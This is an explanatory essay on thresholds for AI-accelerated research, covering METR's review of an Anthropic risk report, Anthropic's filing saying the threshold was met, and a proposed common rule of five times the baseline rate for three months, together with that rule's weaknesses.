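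In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it. Based on colleagues' later report on October, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it by then.

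No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A warning that comes slightly too soon is still useful, so a company that is close to the threshold and can't measure its position precisely has good reason to act as if it had crossed it. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

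On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a revised filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

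In an earlier version of the filing, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In a version a week later, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic had therefore missed at least one break while it was happening, even though it had complete access to its own data and had assigned staff to watch for one.

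Acting on expectations is a sensible response to that problem. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic assessments of whether its models behave as intended. These measures take time to set up and would come late if Anthropic waited for a clear slope in finished models. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted those for future models from METR's report and didn't state in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when.

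### A threshold that outsiders can check

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that relies only on past scores. They wanted a minimum that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should all be able to accept. OpenAI's policy refers to a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the old trend for at least three months:

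(new score − earlier score) ÷ years between them ≥ 5 × baseline yearly rate

The earlier score comes from the company's previous record model, or from an older one if the last two records are less than three months apart. A company that moves at five times the normal rate for three months makes 1.25 years of progress, which puts it one year ahead of trend. A year at Anthropic's doubled rate also puts a company one year ahead.

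The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If progress became 50% faster every year, comparing each year with the previous one would always give a ratio of 1.5, while comparing it with a fixed baseline year would give a ratio above 5 after four years.

Mythos Preview fell well short of this threshold. It gained about 16 points over Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier, and would have needed about 30. A threshold this high is unlikely to produce false alarms. Over three months, an error of 3 points changes the ratio by about 0.7, which could make a true ratio of 1.5 look like a doubling but could not bring it close to 5.

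The rule is deliberately backward-looking. A company achieves a new model's gains before it can use that model for research, so progress may be about to get even faster by the time the scores meet the threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they intend the rule as a minimum, with each company setting a stricter threshold of its own. A company could also delay a release to lower its measured rate of progress, so they suggest outside auditors might need to see models earlier.

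The test's larger weakness is that it ignores how long an acceleration lasts. The claimed equivalence between the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds holds for three months in one case and a year in the other. A company that progressed at twice its old rate for five years would end up five years ahead of its old trend without ever meeting the test. METR estimates that Anthropic had already completed the first year of such a run. A rule that also counted the total distance from the old trend would catch this kind of break, but any error in the baseline would then grow every year.
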